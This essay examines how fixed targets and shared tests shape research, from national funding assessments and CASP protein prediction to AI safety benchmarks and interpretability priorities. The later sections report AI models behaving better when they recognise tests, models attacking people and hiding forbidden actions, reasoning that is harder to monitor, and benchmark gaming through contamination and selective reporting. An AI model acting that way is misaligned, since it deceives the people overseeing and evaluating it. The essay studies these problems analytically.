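Several governments give universities money or status according to measures of their research. If fixed measures strongly distort science, the distortion should be visible in these national assessments. The best-known example is Australia, which began in the 1990s to distribute some funding by number of publications. Linda Butler reported in 2003 that Australian scientists had published many more papers, and that the increase was largest in journals with relatively little impact. Her finding became a standard warning against counting papers. In 2017 Peter van den Besselaar and two colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that the average impact of Australian papers had improved after the change. Butler disagreed, and the case remains unsettled.

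Britain changed its criteria, which makes the scientists' response easier to see. Henk Moed found that they published more papers before the 1992 assessment, which asked for total publication counts. The government then announced that the 1996 assessment would emphasize quality, and scientists gradually published more in highly cited journals. The second response may have been what the government wanted. Both responses are changes in national trends, which could have had other causes.

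In Italy the response looks more like gaming. After a 2010 reform, academics had to meet numerical thresholds, including some for citations, to qualify for promotion. Alberto Baccini and two colleagues found that Italian papers then received a growing share of their citations from other Italians, and that this share rose faster than in comparable rich countries. The comparison makes the reform a plausible cause. Real collaboration could explain some of the extra citations, but it is hard to see why it would have increased so much more in Italy at that time.

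Together, these studies give fairly good evidence that academics respond to whatever the government counts. They give much less evidence about whether academics gave up harder or more important problems, because a database of papers does not include research that nobody attempted.

### What happens without a target

A target can also prevent researchers from choosing an easy result after the fact. Suppose a team tests a heart drug and measures twenty things about each patient. If the drug does nothing and the measures are independent, there is still about a 64 percent chance that at least one measure will look significantly better or worse by the usual 5 percent standard. The team can then build its paper around that measure.

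Around 2000, American researchers began to register their trials publicly and declare the main outcome in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and found that 17 of the 30 published before 2000 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Better ordinary care may explain part of the drop, since it leaves less room for a new treatment to help. But the drop is so large that many of the earlier successes were probably less solid than they looked. In this case, contrary to the usual complaint, the fixed target made success harder to demonstrate.

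Targets can also help a funder stop a failing project, which the people running it are often reluctant to do. Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein studied 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. Small companies that had never brought a drug to market were more likely than large ones to move a drug from the first stage of testing to the second. Their drugs then did worse in the second stage and were less likely to win approval. The pattern was strongest among small companies with plenty of cash. Guedj and Scharfstein argue that the managers of a company with one promising drug have little to gain from giving up on it, whereas a large company can move its staff to another drug.

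The two kinds of company differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it fits a common situation in research. A laboratory that has spent five years on one approach will rarely be the first to announce that the approach has failed. If the funder and the laboratory never agreed on what would count as failure, the funder may not notice it for years, and may seem unfair when it finally acts. BBN's researchers had a target of misunderstanding under 10 percent of sentences, so they knew in 1976 that they had missed it when their figure was 57 percent.

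### Milestones that can change

In 2017, when ARPA-E had been making awards for only about six years, the National Academies warned that pressure to show short-term successes would pose a significant risk to its long-term mission. A director who needed good news every year could easily get it by funding safer projects, which would produce patents and products sooner. The warning deserves less weight than the cancer study because it was an expert committee's judgment, and the committee had no way to compare ARPA-E with a similar agency under more pressure.

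The same committee approved of ARPA-E's frequent technical milestones, which program directors can revise when the research turns up something unexpected. Each milestone guides decisions about one project, and nobody has to present it to Congress as an achievement. The milestones are more flexible than Tony Tether's "go/no-go" reviews at DARPA.

If milestones can change, a team is less likely to get stuck working toward a pointless demonstration, but it can also argue for an easier milestone. A good program director should be able to tell a real discovery from an excuse, but it is unclear how often directors manage this. In its first years, ARPA-E rarely ended a project early, which could mean that its directors rescued many troubled projects or that they were too willing to change the milestones.

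Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest a different remedy: putting tasks that are easy to measure in one job and tasks that are hard to measure in another. The employer can then reward the first worker for results without drawing the second away from her work. In the earlier example, a funder could give a fifth of its resources to a demonstration team and the rest to a foundational team. It would get the full value of 2.24 even if demonstrations earned all the public credit.

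Strategic Computing had some of this separation. A different DARPA office paid universities for the vision research, and Carnegie Mellon tested its own small vehicle in a Pittsburgh park. By December 1984 the vehicle could drive outdoors without frequent stops, five months before Martin Marietta's first public demonstration. But according to Roland and Shiman, the vision researchers and their managers worried that public demonstrations were taking over the larger program. Separate teams can still compete for the same budget, and a funder that cuts work it cannot measure will cut the foundational team first.

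## When has a shared test sped research up?

DARPA's first speech program ended in disagreement over whether Harpy had passed, partly because nobody had agreed beforehand how to test it. When the agency returned to speech research in the 1980s, it chose the test first and gave every team the same one. Computer scientists call this the common task method. It has since spread to translation, image recognition and biology, and its supporters credit it with much of the progress in those fields.

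### How a shared test works

Suppose a funder wants computers to transcribe telephone calls. It pays people to record thousands of calls and transcribe them. It gives most of the recordings and transcripts to any research group that wants them and keeps the rest hidden. On a fixed date, the groups receive the hidden recordings without the transcripts and send back their systems' guesses. A scorer with no system of its own counts the mistakes, using a formula everyone has seen. The groups then meet to explain their methods, and the funder collects new recordings for the next round.

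Because the final recordings are hidden, a system that has only memorized the published transcripts will do badly. Using the same data for every group makes scores comparable, since a group that reports a 10 percent error rate on its own recordings may have picked clear speakers. New rounds are needed because people gradually fit their systems to any test they take often enough.

The method partly grew out of an attack on the field by John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs. In 1966 a government committee he chaired reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and American funding for it nearly disappeared for about two decades. Three years later Pierce attacked speech recognition too, comparing its appeal to that of a scheme for turning water into gasoline. He thought researchers were winning money with glamorous demonstrations and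 learning little from them.

DARPA funded a speech program in the 1970s despite Pierce's criticism, but a manager who wanted to fund the field again in the mid-1980s needed an answer to it, and an error rate measured by an independent laboratory was a good one. From 1987 the agency organized most of its speech and language research around shared tests, and the government's standards laboratory did much of the scoring. The linguist Mark Liberman has recalled that some researchers disliked the regular testing and compared it to being back in first grade. According to a summary of his 2011 talk published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), the tests were originally a protection against fraud. He came to think their most important effects might be that newcomers could enter the field more easily and researchers learned from one another faster.

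Newcomers still needed the data. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) explains that the Linguistic Data Consortium began in 1992 because researchers' limited access to data was holding the field back. Some of the most useful data had been created for other purposes. For example, a group at IBM taught computers to translate using the records of the Canadian parliament, which clerks had published in English and French.

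Liberman observed that error rates on a shared test tend to fall by a steady percentage each year, mostly through small improvements, until they reach a limit set by the task and the quality of the data. On one well-known collection of telephone conversations, the share of words the best systems got wrong fell by about 9 percent a year, from more than 40 percent in the mid-1990s to about 6 percent in 2016, roughly the same as professional transcribers.

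It is hard to say how much of this progress the tests caused, because computers also became much faster and recordings more plentiful. Supporters of the method point out that machine learning has succeeded mainly in fields that had shared tests. But such tests are easiest to set up where people can easily recognize a right answer, and those problems may be easier to solve anyway.

### Two decades of predicting proteins

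The best-documented shared test in science is CASP, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and this shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but working out the shape by experiment can take years. In the early 1990s several groups reported success in predicting shapes by computer. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) reports that their methods did much worse on real problems, and that some of the successes may have been "predictions" of shapes the researchers already knew.

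John Moult of the University of Maryland and his colleagues started CASP in 1994 to rule this out. Every two years, laboratories that are about to finish working out a protein's structure give the organizers its amino acid sequence and keep the structure secret. Groups typically have three weeks to return a prediction, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, and the organizers choose proteins that are harder to predict, on average, than a random new structure. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental result, knowing each group only by a number.

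CASP's main score, GDT-TS, runs from 0 to 100. The scorer lays the predicted shape over the real one, finds what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, and averages the four percentages. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, about the width of a small atom.) According to Lupas and colleagues, a score around 20 is close to random, 50 means the overall shape is right, and above 80 the details are increasingly right too. They put experimental accuracy at about 95.

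In the first contest, predictions for proteins without a known relative were essentially random. Results improved until 2002 and then largely stalled until 2016. In 2018 the best scores on hard proteins jumped from around 40 to over 60, as several groups began using deep learning, a way of training large neural networks on data. The AI company DeepMind, a newcomer, came first with its AlphaFold system, although AlphaFold produced the best prediction for only about a third of the proteins.

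In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4. Even on the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the next best predictions were below 60. Moult concluded that the problem was solved for single protein chains. The result was so surprising that one assessor said the group, then known only as number 427, was either close to solving the problem or cheating. Lupas's laboratory had measurements from a protein but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure, so it entered the protein in the contest. Nobody could have looked up the answer, and AlphaFold2's prediction was good enough for the laboratory to solve the structure.

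### The test, the data and DeepMind

CASP made the result believable, and in 2018 it had shown everyone which ideas were working. It also gave DeepMind, which had no reputation in biology, a well-defined problem and a fair way to prove itself. But the contest could not produce a breakthrough by itself, since it had run in much the same form throughout the 14 years of slow progress.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on roughly 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, which biologists have been adding to since 1971. Lupas and colleagues estimate that the data behind AlphaFold2 took decades of work and many billions of dollars of public money. The model also used the much larger public collections of protein sequences. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so comparing related sequences gives clues to the protein's shape.

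CASP added RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds into complicated shapes, in 2022, and groups applied the same deep learning methods to it. In the 2024 round, these methods did no better than older ones, and almost every prediction was poor unless a similar structure was already known. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, think the most likely reason is a lack of data. The Protein Data Bank released only 116 structures containing RNA alone in 2024, out of well over 10,000 in total. RNA may also be harder to predict than proteins, but the comparison still strongly suggests that a good test and a good method are not enough. Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, similarly found that general-purpose AI agents predicted protein structures reasonably well when they could use the public databases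 and much worse when they could not.

DeepMind's contribution is harder to isolate. It could keep a mixed team of biologists, physicists and engineers working full time on one system for several years. Its 2021 paper listed 19 people as equal contributors, which would be awkward at a university, where careers depend heavily on being first author. After winning in 2018, the team largely abandoned the first AlphaFold design, which predicted distances between amino acids and then built a shape from them in a separate step. Its successor was trained to predict the final shape directly.

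Other groups were catching up, however. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* notes that they had also made major improvements by 2020. In July 2021, the same month that DeepMind published its full method, David Baker's group at the University of Washington published a system nearly as accurate as AlphaFold2. Baker's group already knew that high accuracy was possible and had heard DeepMind outline its approach, which must have helped. DeepMind probably brought the result forward by a few years, but nobody could have achieved it in 2020 without the data bank.

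### What protein prediction still cannot do

CASP continued after 2020. The organizers dropped categories that had become too easy and moved on to groups of proteins that fit together, where accuracy rose enormously in 2022. Progress then slowed. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that at least one team in the 2024 round found the right overall fold for each single-protein target, but that several problems remained difficult.

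- Antibodies. Predictions of how an antibody grips its target were poor for three of eight cases in 2024. The two molecules did not evolve together, so the clues from matching mutations are missing.
- Drugs. About half of AlphaFold3's predictions of where a small molecule sits on a protein were accurate enough for a chemist to rely on. Groups did badly at predicting how tightly the molecules bind. The accuracy that Kryshtafovych and colleagues report corresponds to putting about 71 percent of pairs in the right order, when guessing would get 50 percent.
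- Moving proteins. Many proteins switch between shapes. Among ten targets of this kind, groups predicted a previously unknown shape accurately for only one.
- Large proteins. Of the 21 single-protein targets on which even the best prediction scored below 90, only three came from proteins with fewer than 500 amino acids.

The result on drugs shows how narrow a solved problem can be. The organizers later gave the groups the true structures and asked them to predict binding strength again. Their predictions were no better, so more accurate structures would not have helped with that task.

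The 2026 round of CASP aimed to encourage breakthroughs in areas where deep learning had not yet produced them (CASP, 2026). Its call for new proteins advised laboratories that a structure AlphaFold3 can already model well is probably too easy. Needing harder structures makes the contest more difficult to run, because the organizers depend on laboratories to donate them and delay publishing them. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and China's supercomputing center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including antibody complexes, by running several prediction programs and choosing among their answers. The ranking does not show how close the team's predictions came to the real structures.

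### A price that an industry adopted

A public target can sometimes serve some of the purposes of a shared test without a contest. For example, ARPA-E's grid storage target of $100 per kilowatt-hour became a benchmark for the whole industry. Azoulay and colleagues cite a 2017 report that one company, Eos Energy Storage, had brought its battery systems below that target.

The number was useful because buyers care about cost, and any company or investor could compare a product with it. But it doesn't account for how long a battery lasts. Ignoring interest and lost energy, a battery that costs $100 per kilowatt-hour of capacity and lasts 1,000 charges costs 10 cents for each kilowatt-hour it delivers. A battery that costs $200 per kilowatt-hour of capacity and lasts 5,000 charges would miss the target, even though it costs only 4 cents for each kilowatt-hour it delivers.

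There is little evidence that the target made storage cheaper. The research company BloombergNEF put the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack for grid storage at about $70 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, although a complete system costs more. Much of the fall in price came from mass production of an established technology, while ARPA-E had been looking for new ones. The target gave the industry a common way to compare products, which is a smaller achievement than speeding up research.

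### Features of a good test

CASP and the later speech tests differ from targets that distort research in four ways. The score measures what people want, or something close to it. Participants can't know the answers in advance. The organizers renew the test before people learn to exploit it. When somebody passes, the work continues on a harder version.

| | Score close to the aim | Answers unknown in advance | Test renewed | Work continued after success |
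|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASP | Yes for structure, less so for drug design | Yes | Every two years | Yes, on harder problems |
| DARPA's speech tests from 1987 | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes, on more natural speech |
| ARPA-E's storage target | Partly | Does not apply to a price | No | Yes, companies kept cutting costs |
| DARPA's speech program of the 1970s | Only for a narrow kind of sentence | Partly, since teams knew which sentences were allowed | No | No |

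Even the better speech tests scored systems imperfectly. They mostly counted wrong words, so a system that heard "do approve the loan" instead of "do not approve the loan" made only one mistake in five words, although it had reversed the meaning.

These features are easier to see in hindsight, and CASP had most of them throughout its years of slow progress. They seem to keep a test reliable, so that researchers find out early whether an idea works, but coming up with good ideas depends on other things.

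### Better methods or better questions?

The usual objection to a shared test is that it encourages everyone to improve the same methods on the same question. Hirschman, Mariani and colleagues accept in *Evaluation and Assessment Techniques* that competitive tests of language systems greatly stimulated practical work in the United States, but add that they narrowed research more than in Europe. In CASP, 11 of the 20 highest-ranking groups for the protein from Lupas's laboratory submitted the output of another group's public program as their best answer, sometimes with minor changes. In 2024 most groups built their systems around some version of AlphaFold, and the best usually did only slightly better than AlphaFold alone.

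The use of AI benchmarks, the shared tests of machine learning, has become similarly concentrated. Bernard Koch and three colleagues found that between 2015 and 2020, researchers in most areas increasingly relied on a few datasets. Those may have been the best datasets, but a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks for language models, led by Andrew Bean of Oxford, found that only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Researchers may therefore be spending a lot of effort on differences that are due to chance.

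Many AI benchmarks also lack the features that protect CASP. Their questions are often public, so they can end up in a model's training data. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and his colleagues wrote roughly 1,200 new arithmetic problems to match a popular set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, although the leading models' scores hardly dropped.

Companies can also test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tried 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions that would each get 80 percent right in the long run took a 1,000-question test, and their mistakes were independent, the best would score about 82.5 percent on average through luck alone. Versions of one model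 tend to make the same mistakes, so the real advantage would usually be smaller.

Repeated use does not always ruin a test, however. Benjamin Recht and three colleagues built a new version of ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that researchers had used for years. Every system did 11 to 14 percentage points worse on the new photographs, but the systems that had done best on the old ones generally still did best.

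Shared tests have also helped unfashionable methods win acceptance quickly. In 2012 most computer vision specialists did not use neural networks. That year a team from the University of Toronto entered one in the ImageNet contest and made errors on about 15 percent of the photographs, against 26 percent for the runner-up. Within a few years most of the field had switched. DeepMind's victories at CASP had a similar effect in biology. A panel reviewing proposals could have dismissed either team as outsiders, but specialists could not easily dismiss a large lead on a test they had all accepted.

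The objection is therefore more convincing about research questions than about methods. A group that thinks biologists should study how a protein folds, rather than the shape it ends up in, cannot win a contest that scores only the final shape, so somebody else has to fund that work. CASP's organizers can add categories, as they did with RNA and moving proteins, but only where laboratories can supply answers to score against. Nobody has measured how much research on other questions the contest displaced.

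## Has alignment research drifted toward results that are easy to show?

CASP's organizers can check predictions of a protein's structure against the real one once a laboratory has measured it. Alignment researchers have no comparable way to check their work, so they judge progress by indirect measures. Some now worry that the field is choosing problems to suit those measures.

### Why progress is hard to measure

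The AI systems that worry alignment researchers most are more capable than any that exist, so researchers can only study current models and hope that what they learn applies to later ones. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, studies what goes on inside models. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025), the team accepts that it can rarely study its real goal directly, because future models will differ from today's in many ways.

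A model may also behave well only because it recognizes a test. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. Its researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that appeared when it recognized a test. When they subtracted that pattern and ran the tests again, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The true rate could be higher, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, or lower, because the subtraction itself might have caused some of the bad behavior.

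Researchers also disagree about what they are trying to achieve. In a comment on the DeepMind post, Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, complained that large parts of the field no longer aim at the kind of understanding that could solve misalignment. Others replied that they don't expect anyone to "solve" alignment, and that many modest improvements could still greatly reduce the risk. A modest tool for monitoring present models looks like a distraction to Ngo but like progress to his critics, so they could agree on who is working on what and still disagree about whether the field has drifted.

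### Safety scores that follow general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measured anything besides general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and found the weighted combination on which the models differed most. This "capabilities score" accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the ordinary tests. They then calculated the correlation between each safety benchmark's ranking of the models and the ranking by capabilities score, where 1 means the rankings are identical and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The ordinary tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

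| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats people of different groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists tricks for obtaining harmful answers | −0.31 |
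| Sycophancy | It does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied closely followed models' general ability. A company could therefore train a larger model, watch its TruthfulQA score rise and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing" and thought it could happen without intent to deceive, because people tend to assume that a safety team's papers are about safety, and applicants describe their work in whatever terms a funder likes. Ren and colleagues did not measure how often either happens.

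Truthfulness is valuable even if it comes with general ability. But Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should mostly leave such properties alone, because they will improve anyway, and work on the ones that larger models do not fix. This advice is sensible, but their method can be unfair to some research. For example, GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, was designed for experiments on whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Such an experiment compares ways of supervising a model, so the 0.78 correlation between GPQA scores and capability is a poor measure of the experiment's value. Ren and colleagues reply that rules about the proper use of a benchmark tend to erode once it becomes popular.

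The estimates are also rough. Ren and colleagues called a correlation low if it was below 0.4, but with only 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. More importantly, they examined the benchmarks at only one point in time. They showed that people could mistake general progress for safety progress, but not that researchers had moved toward work where this mistake was easy to make.

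### Do newer safety tests measure safety?

If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often agreed only weakly. A company therefore cannot report the score on one bias benchmark as the model's bias. Each benchmark may still be sound, because "bias" may cover several different problems.

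Companies seem to report convenient safety numbers. BBQ, one of the most common bias tests, uses questions that invite a model to rely on stereotypes. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests better than their rankings on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had warned in 2024 against using one part of BBQ as a safety measure, yet two years later BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result in commercial model releases. This is fairly direct evidence about what companies report, but weaker evidence about what their researchers work on.

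Tests of AI agents have other problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four of them using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each safe or unsafe. The main score is the harmonic mean of the share of unsafe records the model catches and the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 1 on the first measure and 0.527 on the second, for a score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable answers scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

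Another test, AgentHarm, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent can look safe because it is incompetent. Of the 18 models that completed three of the tests, the safest on AgentHarm was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that wrongly labeled 96 percent of R-Judge's harmless records as unsafe, so lack of skill probably explains part of its good result. TruthfulQA has the opposite problem, because more skill makes a model look safer. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge, AgentHarm still correlated fairly well (0.72) with a separate test of harmful requests, which suggests that it measures something real but narrower than safety.

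*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed about 210 safety benchmarks. Only 38 percent based their definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard, and 68 percent judged models on single exchanges, although an agent can do harm through a long series of steps. Some of this weakness is common to AI benchmarks in general. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review led by Andrew Bean found that 27 percent of 445 benchmarks relied at least partly on examples that were convenient to collect. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) suggests that researchers may do better by checking one narrow property at a time, such as whether a model declines harmful requests.

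### Problems that decision makers cannot see

Even perfect measures would not help with a problem that nobody thinks to measure. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, discusses such problems in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025). Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it and are therefore unlikely to release a system until it is solved. An illegible problem is so obscure that they may release the system anyway.

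Dai argues that work on legible problems can do harm by removing a reason to delay a dangerous system. Suppose a legible problem will delay such a system for six years, or for four if more researchers work on it. Suppose also that a few people working on an illegible problem have a 15 percent chance of solving it each year, which gives them a 62 percent chance within six years but only 48 percent within four. The extra work on the legible problem would then make the system more likely to arrive before the illegible one is solved.

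But if leaders would release the system after four years anyway, the extra work has no downside and solves one problem in time. Several commenters on the essay thought this scenario more realistic. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Dai also acknowledges an argument he attributes to Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, that a legible problem, such as aligning current models, may be a necessary step toward a less legible one, such as aligning much more capable systems.

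Readers asked for examples, and Dai listed some in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*. One is whether AI systems will be good enough at philosophy to help with safety research. Another is that AI systems may coordinate so well that power becomes concentrated. Neither problem has an obvious benchmark, and a company would have trouble telling whether a team working on them had made progress. One commenter wrote that alignment work at AI companies is almost by definition work on legible problems.

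This account of how drift could happen is plausible, but Dai doesn't count how many researchers work on each kind of problem. Important illegible problems are also difficult to tell from confused ones, since both are hard to explain. A funder who wants to support work on illegible problems might reasonably start by paying someone to state one clearly, which Dai considers almost as valuable as solving it.

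### Too few bets?

In June 2026 the founders of Resolution, a new nonprofit that plans to pursue many theoretical and experimental approaches at once, argued more broadly that most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. In their view, experiments can show that a method works on the models researchers tried, but not when it will stop working. They also think a researcher who joins a company to try something different will have trouble resisting urgent work on current systems.

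Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, so he knows how the companies operate. But the founders gave no figures, and they were raising money for an alternative. Some older evidence comes from Oscar Delaney and two colleagues, who sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches. They found few or no papers on some subjects, including designing systems that are safe from the start and keeping groups of interacting AI systems safe.

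Pursuing nine approaches in parallel gives little protection if they all depend on one assumption, such as that methods that work on present models will also work on much more capable ones. Counting papers by subject does not show how many depend on that assumption.

The companies' best reply is that work on present models provides real feedback, without which researchers easily fool themselves. Nanda's team at DeepMind learned this from its own long-term research. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to name. The team measured progress partly by how accurately a few of these parts could reproduce the original activity. It improved this accuracy without finding out whether the parts were useful, and according to *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, it learned far more from practical tasks. The team had expected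 detectors built from these parts to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't, so it cut back the research.

In that case, the ambitious, long-term project had drifted toward a convenient metric, and a practical task exposed the problem. The team now advises researchers to choose a task on which success would change their minds about the final goal. It warns that this can go wrong too. For example, a lie detector that only catches models openly planning to lie would score well on an easy test but miss more careful deception.

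Ngo objected that nobody, not even Newton or Darwin, could have predicted the uses of the most important discoveries. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* grants that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and says that the team disagrees about how much of it to do. It usually advises looking for signs of success within a couple of weeks, though the team lets people continue if they still have good ideas. Scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute pulled ahead of their peers only after four or five years, but experiments on AI models are much faster than experiments in biology.

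### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023 OpenAI set what is probably the best-known deadline in alignment research. It announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent systems within four years. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a very large scale. OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured. It said a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convinced other experts, but it set no fixed test for success.

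The team's main early experiment addressed whether people could train a system more capable than themselves. It used a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, to supervise the training of GPT-4. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, much better than its supervisor. The method worked less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to real alignment training. The researchers could show this result on existing models, but they also discussed how the experiment differed from the future problem. It looks like a reasonable first step rather than an easy way to meet a deadline.

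In May 2024, ten months into the four years, Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his group had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. These accounts come from people who had left or who spoke anonymously, but they agree with one another.

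The main problem therefore seems to have been a lack of resources. General Groves could move people and money within the Manhattan Project, whereas Leike had to compete with product teams for computing power. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share would have shrunk. If the company's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 2.5 percent of the total by 2026. Ten months is too short to tell whether the deadline would have distorted the research.

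### Anthropic's shorter horizon

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. At the time, its interpretability team mainly aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that over the previous year the team had moved toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

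Lindsey explains that fully describing a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while the need for practical tools had grown. Anthropic's models and others had attacked real people and systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and researchers needed to find out why. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems this way much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

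*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more promising approach, which trains two copies of a model together. The first describes a snapshot of the model's internal activity in words, and the second tries to rebuild it from the description alone. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this tool to find cases in which the model believed it was in a test but did not say so, and they checked these findings by other methods. The training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than true descriptions, so this work also relies on a proxy. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

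Most of this looks like sensible learning. The team had worked on the ambitious program for years, found it harder than another approach and changed its mind. It did not abandon a promising method to prepare for a demonstration, as Martin Marietta's engineers had to do with their vehicle. Still, the explanation comes from the team itself, and a company with embarrassing incidents will naturally value a team that can investigate them. The case for suspecting distortion would be stronger if the team passed up a good new way to explain whole models because it would take three years.

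Anthropic's decision came a year after DeepMind's team made a similar change. Each choice can be reasonable by itself, but together they may leave too few people on the long-term problem, an effect that neither company has to consider. Some of that work continues elsewhere. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) discusses findings from the company Goodfire that the individual units of language models are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. Nobody outside the largest companies knows whether this is true of their private models. If it is, fully explaining those models may be more feasible than it seemed when the two teams turned away from that goal.

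### Evidence that would decide the matter

To show drift, someone would have to compare the field's work across several years. Published papers are a poor guide because they leave out projects that researchers abandoned or never dared to propose. A better record would list every project at the main companies and nonprofits, with its staff, computing power and most important assumption. Detecting a fall in the share of long-term projects from 30 to 20 percent would require data on about 290 projects from each of two periods.

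Such a fall could still result from learning. The study of cancer trials suggests a way to tell the difference, because it compared cancers for which companies could test drugs quickly with cancers for which they could not. An evaluator could ask researchers to rate the importance of alignment problems without knowing who works on them, then check whether problems without a quick test get less attention than equally important problems with one. If the gap were larger at companies than at groups with long-term funding, pressure to show results would be the likely cause. A survey could also ask researchers what they would work on if they had five years of guaranteed funding. If most named their current project, the claim that this pressure distorts their choices would be much weaker.

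The companies' case for studying present models needs a different test. Researchers could publish their methods for detecting bad behavior, predict how well each will work on future models, and let an independent group try them on new models a year later. The trial should include bad behavior that appeared by accident as well as behavior that researchers planted. If the best methods usually remained the best, the companies would have good evidence that their lessons carry over. If the methods regularly failed on the new models, Resolution's demand for better theory would be much more persuasive. After several rounds, researchers could also see whether the predictions get worse when new models are much more capable than old ones.

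## Which designs are being tried for alignment now?

Since 2024, governments and philanthropists have started several programs on alignment and related safety problems, and AI companies run teams of their own. These efforts differ in almost all their rules, including who picks the problem and who can stop the work. Most are too new to judge by results, but we can compare their rules with those of older institutions.

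### A program that changed its goal

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which is modeled on DARPA, has the longest record. Its first program director, the software engineer David Dalrymple, started from a weakness of testing. An evaluator learns little about how an AI system would answer questions she did not ask, however many she did ask. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only after a proof that the system would stay within agreed limits.

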